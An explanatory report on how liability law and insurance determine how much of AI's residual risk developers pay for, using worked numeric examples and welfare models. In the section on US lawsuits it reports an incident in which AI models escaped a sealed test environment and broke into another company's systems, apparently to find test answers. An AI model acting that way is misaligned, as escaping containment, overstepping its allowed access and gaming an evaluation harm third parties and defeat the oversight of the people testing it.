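# Liability and insurance designs that keep AI developers exposed to residual risk

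## What does it mean for an AI developer to carry residual risk?

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains artificial intelligence models and releases them for others to use. A criminal might get working attack code from a model, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own through software tools) might wreck the computer systems it has access to. Developers therefore test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse after release. These safeguards lower the chance of harm but do not bring it to zero. The residual risk is the expected harm that remains, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results.

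Someone always carries the residual risk. A court may order the developer to pay for the damage, an insurer may pay on the developer's behalf, or the people harmed may get nothing. The developer's exposure share is the fraction of the expected harm that it pays for itself, from 0 to 1. At 1, the developer internalizes the harm, meaning that it bears the whole cost and so has to count it in its decisions, while at 0 it can ignore the harm as far as money goes. Liability law and insurance contracts do much to determine the developer's share.

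The exposure share matters most for harm to third parties, people who have no dealings with the developer. Customers can partly protect themselves by shopping around. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, argued that if diners know how likely each restaurant is to poison them, they will avoid the dirty ones, and owners will keep their kitchens clean even without liability. A hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack never chose the model, so it cannot put pressure on the developer by switching to a competitor. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, likewise expects market pressure to reinforce the law for accidents that hurt a product's own users, but to do much less for catastrophes that hit outsiders. Harvard's *Legal Theory*, a teaching page on law and economics, gives the similar example of a person who does not have to pay for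 a neighbor's injury and so will not buy a device that would prevent it, even when society would gain.

### The release example

Suppose a developer with $50bn of assets is about to release a model. Over the next year, there is a 2% chance that the model causes a severe harm of $10bn and a 0.1% chance that it causes a catastrophe of $1,000bn. These probabilities are assumed, because a new technology has no loss history from which to estimate them. Other causes have already produced losses this large. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10bn and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at roughly $16 trillion.

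The expected harm is $1.2bn, made up of $200m from the severe case (2% of $10bn) and $1bn from the catastrophe (0.1% of $1 trillion). Most of it is tail risk, a small chance of a loss far larger than the developer or its insurers could pay. Suppose the developer can buy a safeguard for $300m that halves both chances. The safeguard removes $600m of expected harm ($100m severe and $500m catastrophic) and leaves a residual risk of $600m. Society gains if the developer buys it, because it costs half as much as the expected harm it removes.

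The developer pays the whole $300m for the safeguard but gets back only its exposure share of the $600m, so buying it pays off only if that share is above one half. A developer that expected to pay in full for the severe harm and nothing for the catastrophe would have an exposure share of one sixth. The safeguard would save that developer $100m, less than its $300m price, so the developer would be better off not buying it.

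A developer may also pay for safety because its staff care about the victims or because a disaster would damage its reputation. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, doubts that these motives are enough. The leading companies are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars, and when one of them pays for safety research, its rivals get much of the benefit. An accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would hurt the whole industry, so each company has a reason to leave prevention to the others.

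### Care, activity and the two rules of liability

Tort law, which determines when someone who causes an accident must compensate the victim, has two basic rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), negligence is the dominant rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

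Suppose an injurer spends x on care, and an accident causing harm h then has probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care, x\*, minimizes this sum. Under strict liability the injurer pays both parts of the sum, so it chooses x\* out of self-interest. Under negligence, if the courts set the required care at x\*, the injurer spends x\* because spending less would make it liable for the harm and spending more would gain it nothing. The two rules therefore produce the same level of care in this simple model.

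Negligence and strict liability produce different amounts of activity. Care is how safely someone acts, and activity is how much they do. A driver's speed and attention are matters of care, while the number of miles driven is activity. For an AI developer, care covers testing and safeguards, and activity covers how many models it releases, how capable they are and how many people use them. The distinction comes from Shavell's 1980 article, which illustrates it with drivers and pedestrians. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes an injured pedestrian nothing, and so decides how far to drive based only on enjoyment, although every extra mile adds some danger. Under strict liability, the driver pays for pedestrians' losses and so makes a trip only when it is worth more than the expected harm.

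Under negligence, a careful injurer expands its activity until one more unit brings a benefit of only x\*, while the true cost of that unit is x\* + p(x\*)h. The difference, p(x\*)h, is the residual risk, which is the harm to expect even after proper care. A developer that meets the legal standard under a negligence rule has an exposure share of 0 for the risk that its safeguards leave.

In the release example, if courts treat the $300m safeguard as the required care, a developer that buys it owes nothing further. The developer will therefore release any model worth more than $300m to it. Society also bears the $600m of residual risk, so the release is worthwhile for society only if its total benefits exceed $900m. If a model is worth $500m to its developer and nothing to anyone else, the developer releases it and society loses a net $400m.

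Negligence also works poorly where courts cannot see what an injurer did. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court cannot include this in its standard of care, so drivers have too little reason to do it. Under strict liability, they would pay for any harm that resulted from not checking. Courts may find it similarly difficult to judge how hard a developer's staff tried to break a model before release.

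Strict liability can leave each party taking too little care when several contribute to one accident. Parra and Winter (2023) point out in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* that the parties divide a single set of damages, so each pays for only part of the harm. Many AI accidents could involve several parties, such as a developer, a business that built a product on the model and a criminal who misused it.

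### The layers of a loss

A developer can buy insurance against liability. Under a liability policy, the insured firm pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible. Above the deductible, the insurer pays most of the loss, up to the policy limit, and the firm pays a fixed percentage, called coinsurance. The firm must pay any losses above the limit from its own assets. A firm that cannot pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond its assets. The victims bear any losses that the firm and insurer don't pay, unless the government steps in.

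Suppose the developer in the release example has a policy with a $1bn deductible and 20% coinsurance on the next $5bn, which makes the policy limit $4bn. The losses from the two harms would be split as follows.

| Layer of the loss | Who pays | Severe harm ($10bn) | Catastrophe ($1,000bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductible | Developer | $1bn | $1bn |
| Coinsurance in the insured layer | Developer | $1bn | $1bn |
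| Rest of the insured layer | Insurer | $4bn | $4bn |
| Above the limit, while assets last | Developer | $4bn | $48bn |
| Beyond the developer's assets | Victims | $0 | $946bn |

The developer pays $6bn of the severe harm. In the catastrophe it pays $50bn, which is everything it has and 5% of the damage.

Each layer affects the firm's incentives differently. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, explains that a deductible discourages small, avoidable losses, while coinsurance gives the firm a continuing stake once a loss has passed the deductible. The developer also pays a premium for the insurer's $4bn of cover. A safeguard can save the developer money even on losses that the insurer would pay if the premium is risk-priced, meaning that it rises and falls with the developer's own measured risk, but not if the premium is flat.

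### Moral hazard and risk compensation

Moral hazard is the fall in care that follows when someone else will pay for a loss. The phrase became common in the insurance trade in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, according to Parra and Winter. Some people condemned liability insurance altogether because they thought it removed the financial deterrent against negligence. Kenneth Arrow began the economic analysis of moral hazard in 1963 with an article on medical care, in which he asked why the market did not offer people complete insurance.

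Mark Pauly argued in 1968 that complete insurance might not be desirable. Insured patients use more medical care because other policyholders share the bill, which Pauly called "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior." Arrow conceded the point in a published reply, which Penn LDI's short history of the exchange, *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, also quotes. The usual remedy is to leave part of the loss with the insured through a deductible or coinsurance.

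Pauly's patients ran up costs after they fell ill, but with an AI developer the main worry is carelessness before an accident. No contract can list every precaution, just as a car insurance policy does not specify how closely the driver must watch the road. The memo on mandatory AI insurance suggests that an insured AI company might run shallower tests, try only the obvious attacks when attempting to break its model, monitor less and release faster. These are predictions from theory and from other kinds of insurance.

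Risk compensation is taking more risk because a safeguard has made each unit of activity safer. The classic source is a 1975 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman on the first US car safety regulations, which in 1966 required seat belts and other devices in all vehicles. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled finding that the rules led to more accidents but less harmful ones, so the number of drivers killed did not change.

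Later research has not settled how large the effect is. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the protection from the devices appeared to be much larger. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, came closer to Peltzman. After accounting for cautious drivers being more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, they found that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which they attributed to drivers using the extra safety to travel faster. By contrast, Adolph (2019), in *Misapplying moral hazard*, cites a 2007 study by Houston and Richardson in which seat-belt laws reduced both risky driving and deaths among motorcyclists, whom more reckless driving would have endangered. Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece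 of work" and says that critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the response in particular cases.

It is uncertain whether AI developers behave this way. *Notes on risk compensation*, a 2024 essay, suggests that training which makes models more reliable may already have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. The effect should be strong only where fear of an accident is holding a developer back. When a reader objected that developers were not holding back much, the author largely agreed but expected that to change once systems offered very large benefits along with large dangers.

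Adolph objects to treating risk transfer and risk reduction as the same thing, as people often do. Insurance transfers a firm's financial loss to someone else. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous, but the driver can still die, and no insurer can take over that danger. A developer's expected damages from one more release equal its exposure share multiplied by the expected harm from the release. Insurance lowers the exposure share, while a safeguard lowers the expected harm and can leave the exposure share unchanged.

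Suppose that insurance at a flat premium leaves the developer paying one fifth of every loss. The $300m safeguard now saves it only $120m, so moral hazard arises: the developer does not adopt the safeguard, and the expected harm stays at $1.2bn. Risk compensation can be shown by supposing instead that the developer pays for all the harm it causes (setting aside that it could not afford the catastrophe) and that the model would earn it $1bn. Without the safeguard, releasing the model would cost $1.2bn in expected damages, so the developer holds it back. With the safeguard, the release costs $900m ($300m for the safeguard and $600m in expected damages), so the developer goes ahead. The expected harm rises from zero to $600m, all of which the developer pays for. With an exposure share near 0, the same developer would have released the model without the safeguard and left other people with $1.2bn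 of expected harm.

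## How much of the harm do AI developers pay for today?

The sums in the release example hold only if a court orders the developer to pay. As of December 2026, nobody knows how often that would happen. The United States has no federal AI liability law, and the European Union withdrew its draft of one. Victims have to rely on more general rules, which fit some harms much better than others. Insurers cover very little of the largest developers' risk, so those developers would pay most of any court award from their own funds.

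### Suing a developer in the United States

A victim in the United States can bring two main kinds of claim, mostly under state law. One is that the developer was negligent, perhaps by skipping a standard test. The other is that the model was defective, which falls under product liability.

Product liability is strict for manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its design. If a bottle explodes because of such a defect, its maker has to pay however careful the factory was. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so a claim against the developer would more likely concern the design or the warnings. In many states, the victim of a bad design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost, which is close to showing negligence. In the release example, a model without the $300m safeguard might count as defective. If the developer added the safeguard,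 the model probably would not, and the victims would bear the $600m of residual risk.

Courts have not settled whether a model is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide by two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the information in a book is not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The judge distinguished defects in the app's design from the ideas in the chatbot's words. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files looks like failing software, but a developer could argue that attack code written by a model is information,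 like the mushroom guide's.

The victim must also prove causation, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness or the model's defect. Suppose criminals use a model to write code that shuts down a hospital. The hospital may never learn which model they used. Even if it does, the developer can argue that the criminals would have got the same code from a competitor's model or written it themselves.

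Developers are also harder to hold liable when a criminal uses their model to cause the harm, because courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier careless party of responsibility. This defense is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, and weakest when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. A developer that tests whether its model can help with cyberattacks has foreseen them, so its test results could become evidence against it. That helps victims, but it also gives developers some reason to test less thoroughly.

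Much of the damage from a cyberattack is also damage that negligence law seldom compensates. Under the economic loss rule, a business that loses income but suffers no injury or property damage generally cannot recover from a stranger who was merely careless. Income lost to idle factories and missed sales could make up a large part of the losses from a $10bn attack.

Several of these problems did not arise in a July 2026 incident, because no criminal was involved and OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safety guardrails switched off. The models got out of the sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers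 to the test. No contract entitled Hugging Face to anything from OpenAI. It asked for a full record of the models' actions and $100m worth of computing power for community defenses, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote the report. The models did not touch customer data, so a court might find little damage to compensate.

Judges will have more chances to settle these questions. The cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures that CSIS cites from Testudo, an AI insurance firm. The lawsuits include one against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

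### What contracts move to customers

Many victims will sue the business that used the model, because they dealt with it directly. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The business may be able to recover its loss from the developer, depending on the contract between them.

OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports comparable terms at other developers. If a hospital group paid a developer $5m a year and then faced $500m in claims because the model gave its doctors bad advice, it could recover at most $5m under such a cap, or 1% of the loss. Even large companies often accept these terms because only a handful of developers sell the most capable models. The cap does not bind the injured patients,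 who never signed the contract. They can still sue the developer directly, but they face the obstacles described above.

Intellectual property is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google offer customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses if the customers are sued for infringement. Anthropic described its exposure to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators on October 26 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the disclosures include indemnities with no cap. For losses under an uncapped indemnity, the developer's exposure share can be close to 1.

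Copyright has also produced the largest payment by a developer so far, Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors avoided most of the problems that a cyberattack victim would have, because Anthropic had done the copying itself and they could identify which books it had taken. US copyright law also allows fixed damages for each work, so they did not have to prove how much they had lost. The settlement is good evidence that a developer can pay a very large claim, but weak evidence that it would have to pay for a criminal's misuse of its model.

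### The European Union's two directives

The European Union has moved closer to strict liability, though for a narrower group of victims. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to show that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker cannot exclude this liability by contract or reduce what it owes a victim by pointing to a third party who contributed to the harm.

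Only individuals can claim under the directive, however, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. The hospital in the earlier example could not use the directive to recover the cost of its lost records, although a patient injured because of the attack might have a claim. In many member states, a maker can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might try this defense when a model behaves in a way that nobody had seen before.

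The law professor Andrea Bertolini, quoted by CSIS, thinks the revision keeps the limits that made the original 1985 directive largely ineffective. That directive produced few cases and even fewer successful claims. The revision may work better, since it adds presumptions and rules on disclosing evidence. But still only individuals can claim, which excludes most of the business losses from a large cyberattack.

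A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those losses by making negligence claims over AI easier to prove, through court-ordered disclosure and a presumption of causation. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and formally withdrew it in 2025. A business harmed by AI in Europe now depends on the negligence law of each member state. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body cited by CSIS, found that UK law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so victims there usually have to prove negligence too.

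### Fines and unfinished bills

Regulators can fine developers even when no victim sues. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1m per violation. The law targets catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in property damage. A single maximum fine is one thousandth of that property-damage threshold and one ten-thousandth of the severe harm in the release example.

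The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is much higher, at €35m or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. In both places, a developer that follows every rule and still causes a disaster owes no fine, so these penalties do not make it pay for residual risk.

Congress has discussed going further. In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most capable models. According to the reported terms summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would give developers a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and it would override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic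 Risks* (2026) reports a narrower power under discussion, which would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

A duty that only the government can enforce does not compensate anyone, but it would raise the exposure share if victims could also rely on it in court. An override of state law could lower the share if it were broad enough to block ordinary tort claims. The senators had published no text when Stan wrote, so neither effect was certain. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29, and thought it unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

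Other proposals deal with lawsuits directly. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework on catastrophic risks the same day.

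Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. According to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), they are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability for January, when they take control. Bills from the outgoing Congress will lapse then, and President Trump can veto new ones. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. For now, none of these proposals changes what a developer owes.

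### Insurers are withdrawing

Most companies already have some insurance that could pay for harm involving AI. A commercial general liability policy covers a business when it injures outsiders or damages their property. Older policies do not mention AI, so they cover AI losses by default, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI." In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from silent cover they had not priced.

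Insurers are now removing cover for harm from generative AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms that most US liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions. One of them, form CG4047, excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury," which includes defamation, "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The form defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based learning system or a model trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code. According to Lyons, the change was made because a single AI error can lead to thousands of identical claims, and insurers have little loss history from which to set a price.

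State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to an April 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site, cited by CSIS. This figure does not measure how many policies exclude such damage, since insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion. The insurer AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

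Two attempts to map the remaining cover suggest that it varies greatly by type of harm. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of corporate insurance. It found cover available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. Insurers still covered bodily injury and property damage, among other risks, but the Verisk form, released later, removes that cover from general liability policies that adopt it. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found specialist cover for problems such as false output and declining model performance, while older policies often did not address them. They treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit because they relied on insurers' public descriptions, not signed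 contracts.

The new specialist policies are small. Armilla offers up to $25m of cover per customer and AIUC up to $50m. The largest developers can get more, but not nearly enough for the claims they might face. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300m of cover for AI risks in late 2025, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover model providers. Insurers are particularly worried that one fault in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once.

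In its October filing, Anthropic similarly warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a large AI incident, Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The company added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list everything that could go wrong, so the warning does not show that a catastrophe is likely. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one claim, the $1.5bn copyright settlement, Sellers reports. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, wrote that some of the money would come from the company's own funds.

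Developers are therefore considering insuring themselves. Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have looked into setting up a captive insurer, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive can pass part of the risk to outside reinsurers, which insure other insurers. The developer's own group still bears the rest, so the developer's exposure share hardly changes.

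### What an exclusion does to the developer and the victims

An exclusion makes a solvent developer more exposed, because the developer has to pay the damages its insurer would have paid. In the release example, the developer paid $6bn of the $10bn severe harm and its insurer paid $4bn. With an AI exclusion, the developer pays all $10bn. The $300m safeguard cuts the chance of this harm from 2% to 1%, so it now saves the developer $100m in expected damages instead of $60m. If the old policy had a flat premium, the exclusion increases the developer's reward for preventing the severe harm by two thirds.

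When an insurer excludes AI from its coverage, the developer also loses an outside party with a reason to check its work. Once an insurer has issued a policy, it gains when the policyholder's losses fall. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites car insurers that offer safety training, track how customers drive and pay for research into better headlights. Some AI insurers have begun similar work. Beazley, for instance, asks applicants structured questions about how they govern their use of AI.

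An exclusion can also leave victims with less money. In the severe case, they receive $10bn with or without it, because the developer can afford to pay. In the catastrophe, the developer pays its full $50bn either way, but the exclusion removes the insurer's $4bn, so compensation falls from $54bn to $50bn. The exclusion matters more when the company at fault is small. If a start-up with $20m of assets causes $70m of harm, a $50m policy could allow it to pay in full, while an exclusion would leave the victims with $20m at most.

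### A rough estimate of the present share

Nobody has measured a real developer's exposure share, but the release example indicates its likely size. Suppose the developer has $300m of cover, similar to the amount reported for OpenAI, with no deductible. If victims always won full damages, the developer would pay $9.7bn of the severe harm and all of its $50bn of assets in the catastrophe. Its expected payment would be $244m ($194m for the severe harm and $50m for the catastrophe), or 20% of the $1.2bn expected harm. Without insurance the share would be 21%, so today's cover barely reduces the developer's exposure.

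The chance that victims win makes a much larger difference. The chances in the table are assumptions, and the same chance applies to both harms.

| Chance that victims win full damages | Developer's expected payment | Exposure share | Expected damages saved by the $300m safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $244m | 20% | $122m |
| 50% | $122m | 10% | $61m |
| 25% | $61m | 5% | $31m |
| 10% | $24m | 2% | $12m |

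Even if this developer were certain to be held liable, it would not buy the safeguard, because the catastrophe accounts for most of the expected harm and the developer can pay for only 5% of it. For the severe harm alone, the developer would pay for 97% if victims always won and, on average, about 24% if they won a quarter of the time. Better liability law could therefore do a great deal about harms that a developer can afford, but much less about a catastrophe.

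Developers, by contrast, bear most of the cost of caution. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told investors it might delay or cancel a release if a model needed more testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position. A developer that waits gives up revenue, while most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people.

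## If a developer pays for all the harm, does it matter that safeguards make it bolder?

In the earlier example of risk compensation, a developer that paid for all the harm it caused released a model only because a safeguard had made the release cheaper. Expected harm rose from zero to $600m, but society still gained $100m, which is the model's $1bn value minus $300m for the safeguard and $600m for the expected harm.

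In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil applies this reasoning to AI policy. He wants courts to hold developers strictly liable for harm from advanced models, as they do people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Critics worry that this would slow innovation. Weil answers that if the benefits of AI greatly exceed its risks, developers and their customers will pay for the damage and continue at roughly the same pace. Liability would slow them only when the expected damages approach the benefits, which is when society should want them to slow down. If that is right, a safeguard that makes a developer bolder is no cause for worry, because the developer has already taken the extra harm into account.

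### A model of scale

A simple model shows when this argument works. A developer chooses its scale, a, which measures its level of activity. Scale brings a benefit B(a), and each unit of scale causes expected harm h. Society's welfare is the benefit minus the total harm, B(a) − ha. The developer keeps the whole benefit and pays a share s of the harm, so it expands until one more unit brings in exactly what that unit costs it:

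B′(a) = sh

Suppose the benefit at scale a is 12a − a², so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. With an exposure share of 1 and harm of 10 per unit, the developer chooses a scale of 1. The benefit is 11, the harm is 10 and welfare is 1. A free safeguard then lowers the harm per unit to 7, and the developer expands to a scale of 2.5. The benefit is now 23.75 and the total harm is 17.5. Harm has risen by three quarters, but welfare has risen from 1 to 6.25.

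After adding the safeguard, the developer could have stayed at a scale of 1 and made 11 − 7 = 4, but it expanded because that made 6.25. With an exposure share of 1, the developer's profit equals society's welfare, so any expansion that raises its profit also benefits society, whatever the numbers are.

### Why partial exposure is the dangerous case

A developer that pays only part of the harm expands too far. Its last unit of scale brings a benefit of sh and causes harm of h, so society loses (1 − s)h on it. A safeguard that lowers h slightly then has two effects. It makes each of the existing a units safer, which is a gain in proportion to a. It also leads the developer to add units in proportion to s/|B″|, where |B″| measures how quickly the value of extra units falls (it is 2 in this example). Society loses (1 − s)h on each added unit. A small safety gain therefore lowers welfare when

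s(1 − s)h / |B″| > a

With an exposure share of 0.5 and harm of 20 per unit, the developer chooses a scale of 1, and welfare is 11 − 20 = −9. The left side of the condition is 2.5, above 1, so a small improvement in safeguards should lower welfare. If a safeguard lowers the harm per unit to 18, scale rises to 1.5, total harm rises from 20 to 27, and welfare falls to −11.25. Harm per unit must fall below 12, a cut of more than 40%, for society to be better off than without the safeguard.

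The table shows the effect of the same safeguard, which lowers the harm per unit from 20 to 18, at different exposure shares.

| Exposure share | Scale | Total harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 → 6 | 120 → 108 | −84 → −72 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 → 3.75 | 70 → 67.5 | −40.25 → −36.56 |
| 0.5 | 1 → 1.5 | 20 → 27 | −9 → −11.25 |
| 0.6 | 0 → 0.6 | 0 → 10.8 | 0 → −3.96 |
| 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

At an exposure share of 0, there is no risk compensation, because the developer ignores the harm and already expands until more scale would bring it no benefit. At a share of 1, this model is too dangerous to be worth releasing, and the developer holds it back with or without the safeguard. The safeguard backfires at shares in between, where the developer pays for enough of the harm to expand when the harm falls, but not enough to stop at the right point.

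Welfare is far lower when the developer pays for none of the harm than when it pays for half, with or without the safeguard, so risk compensation is no reason to keep exposure low. But a reform that moves the developer only part of the way to full liability can make risk compensation a problem where it was not one before. On the earlier rough estimates, a large developer's share of a $10bn harm is about 24% if victims win a quarter of the time and 97% if they always win, so much of the plausible range lies in the middle.

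The model has one developer and a free safeguard, with numbers chosen to make the effect visible. The closest published counterpart is Hoy and Polborn's *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (2014), which studies many identical people, such as drivers, whose carelessness can hurt one another. Better safety technology always leaves these people better off if nobody's conduct affects anyone else, which corresponds to an exposure share of 1. Otherwise it can leave everyone worse off, and the paper derives a condition for when it does. If each developer pays a share s of its own harm and the rest falls evenly on the group, that condition reduces to the inequality above.

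Hoy and Polborn also find that the effect depends on the type of safeguard. Seat belts and airbags make a crash less severe, which always reduces a driver's reason to take care. Devices that make a crash less likely can either reduce or increase that reason. Better brakes may give a driver more reason to stay attentive, while a drowsiness alarm may lead a driver to skip a rest stop. A tool that helps a developer find flaws in its models might similarly lead it to test more.

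A second counterpart deals with AI directly. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by the research group Modeling Cooperation, describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which competing companies trade safety against performance. After a safety breakthrough, a company can build a more capable system at the same risk, and competition can push it to use the whole safety gain for performance. Breakthroughs help most when companies ignore safety, because those companies are already pushing performance as far as they can. This matches the top row of the table. Modeling Cooperation thinks a breakthrough is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice, since the model produces that result only under restrictive assumptions.

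### What full internalization assumes

Economists prove that liability leads to the right level of care under ideal conditions, which Trout lists: everyone is rational and fully informed, nobody has insurance, the courts work as the law intends, and there are no other market failures. When these conditions fail, a developer may behave as if its exposure share were much lower than 1, even if the law sets it at 1.

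Damages have to cover the whole loss, but they often do not. Negligence law seldom compensates a business for lost income alone, and damages for a death usually reflect what the survivors lost rather than what life was worth to the person who died.

Victims also have to discover the harm and prove who caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Some harms give nobody a claim at all. Weil points out that no one could bring a tort suit over AI systems spreading misinformation or interfering with an election.

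A developer's beliefs about the danger matter as much as its legal liability. A developer that pays for all the harm but thinks its models are half as dangerous as they are will choose the same scale as a well-informed developer that pays for half the harm. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. Competition makes the problem worse, because the developer that most underestimates the danger is likely to release first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) cites work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles showing that even a tax on expected harm is not enough when regulators cannot observe what developers believe.

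Small shortfalls in a developer's exposure multiply into a large one. If damages cover 80% of the loss, victims win 75% of the time and the developer thinks the harm is 80% of its true size, the developer acts as if its exposure share were 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.48, almost exactly the share at which the safeguard in the example backfired. In the largest catastrophes, the developer may also be unable to pay, and there may be nobody left to sue.

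The scale model also assumes that the developer keeps the whole benefit. If consumers gain more than they pay, a developer that pays for all the harm will be too cautious and hold back models that would benefit society. Choi and colleagues find that if a safe model earns a single developer 1 and gives consumers a further benefit of C, and an unsafe model causes harm D, the best liability is D/(1 + C). When consumers gain as much as the developer earns, the developer should pay for half the harm.

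In the scale model, likewise, the best exposure share equals the developer's share of the benefit. An exposure share of 0.5 is ideal if the developer keeps half the benefit but dangerous if it keeps all of it. How much of the harm developers should pay for therefore depends in part on how much of AI's value they will capture, which nobody knows yet.

### Racing

A safeguard can be harmful even when the developer compensates its victims in full (an exposure share of 1), because liability does not make the developer pay for the profits it takes from rivals.

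Suppose two developers can each release a model now or wait six months, when it will be harmless. Releasing early while the other waits would take $500m of profit from the other developer, and users would gain nothing from the earlier date. Each early release would cause $600m of expected harm, all of which the developer would pay for, so both wait. A safeguard then cuts the expected harm of each early release to $300m. Now a developer gains $200m by releasing early if its rival waits, and if its rival releases early, it would rather pay $300m in damages than lose $500m of profit. Both therefore release early, neither takes profit from the other, and total expected harm rises from zero to $600m.

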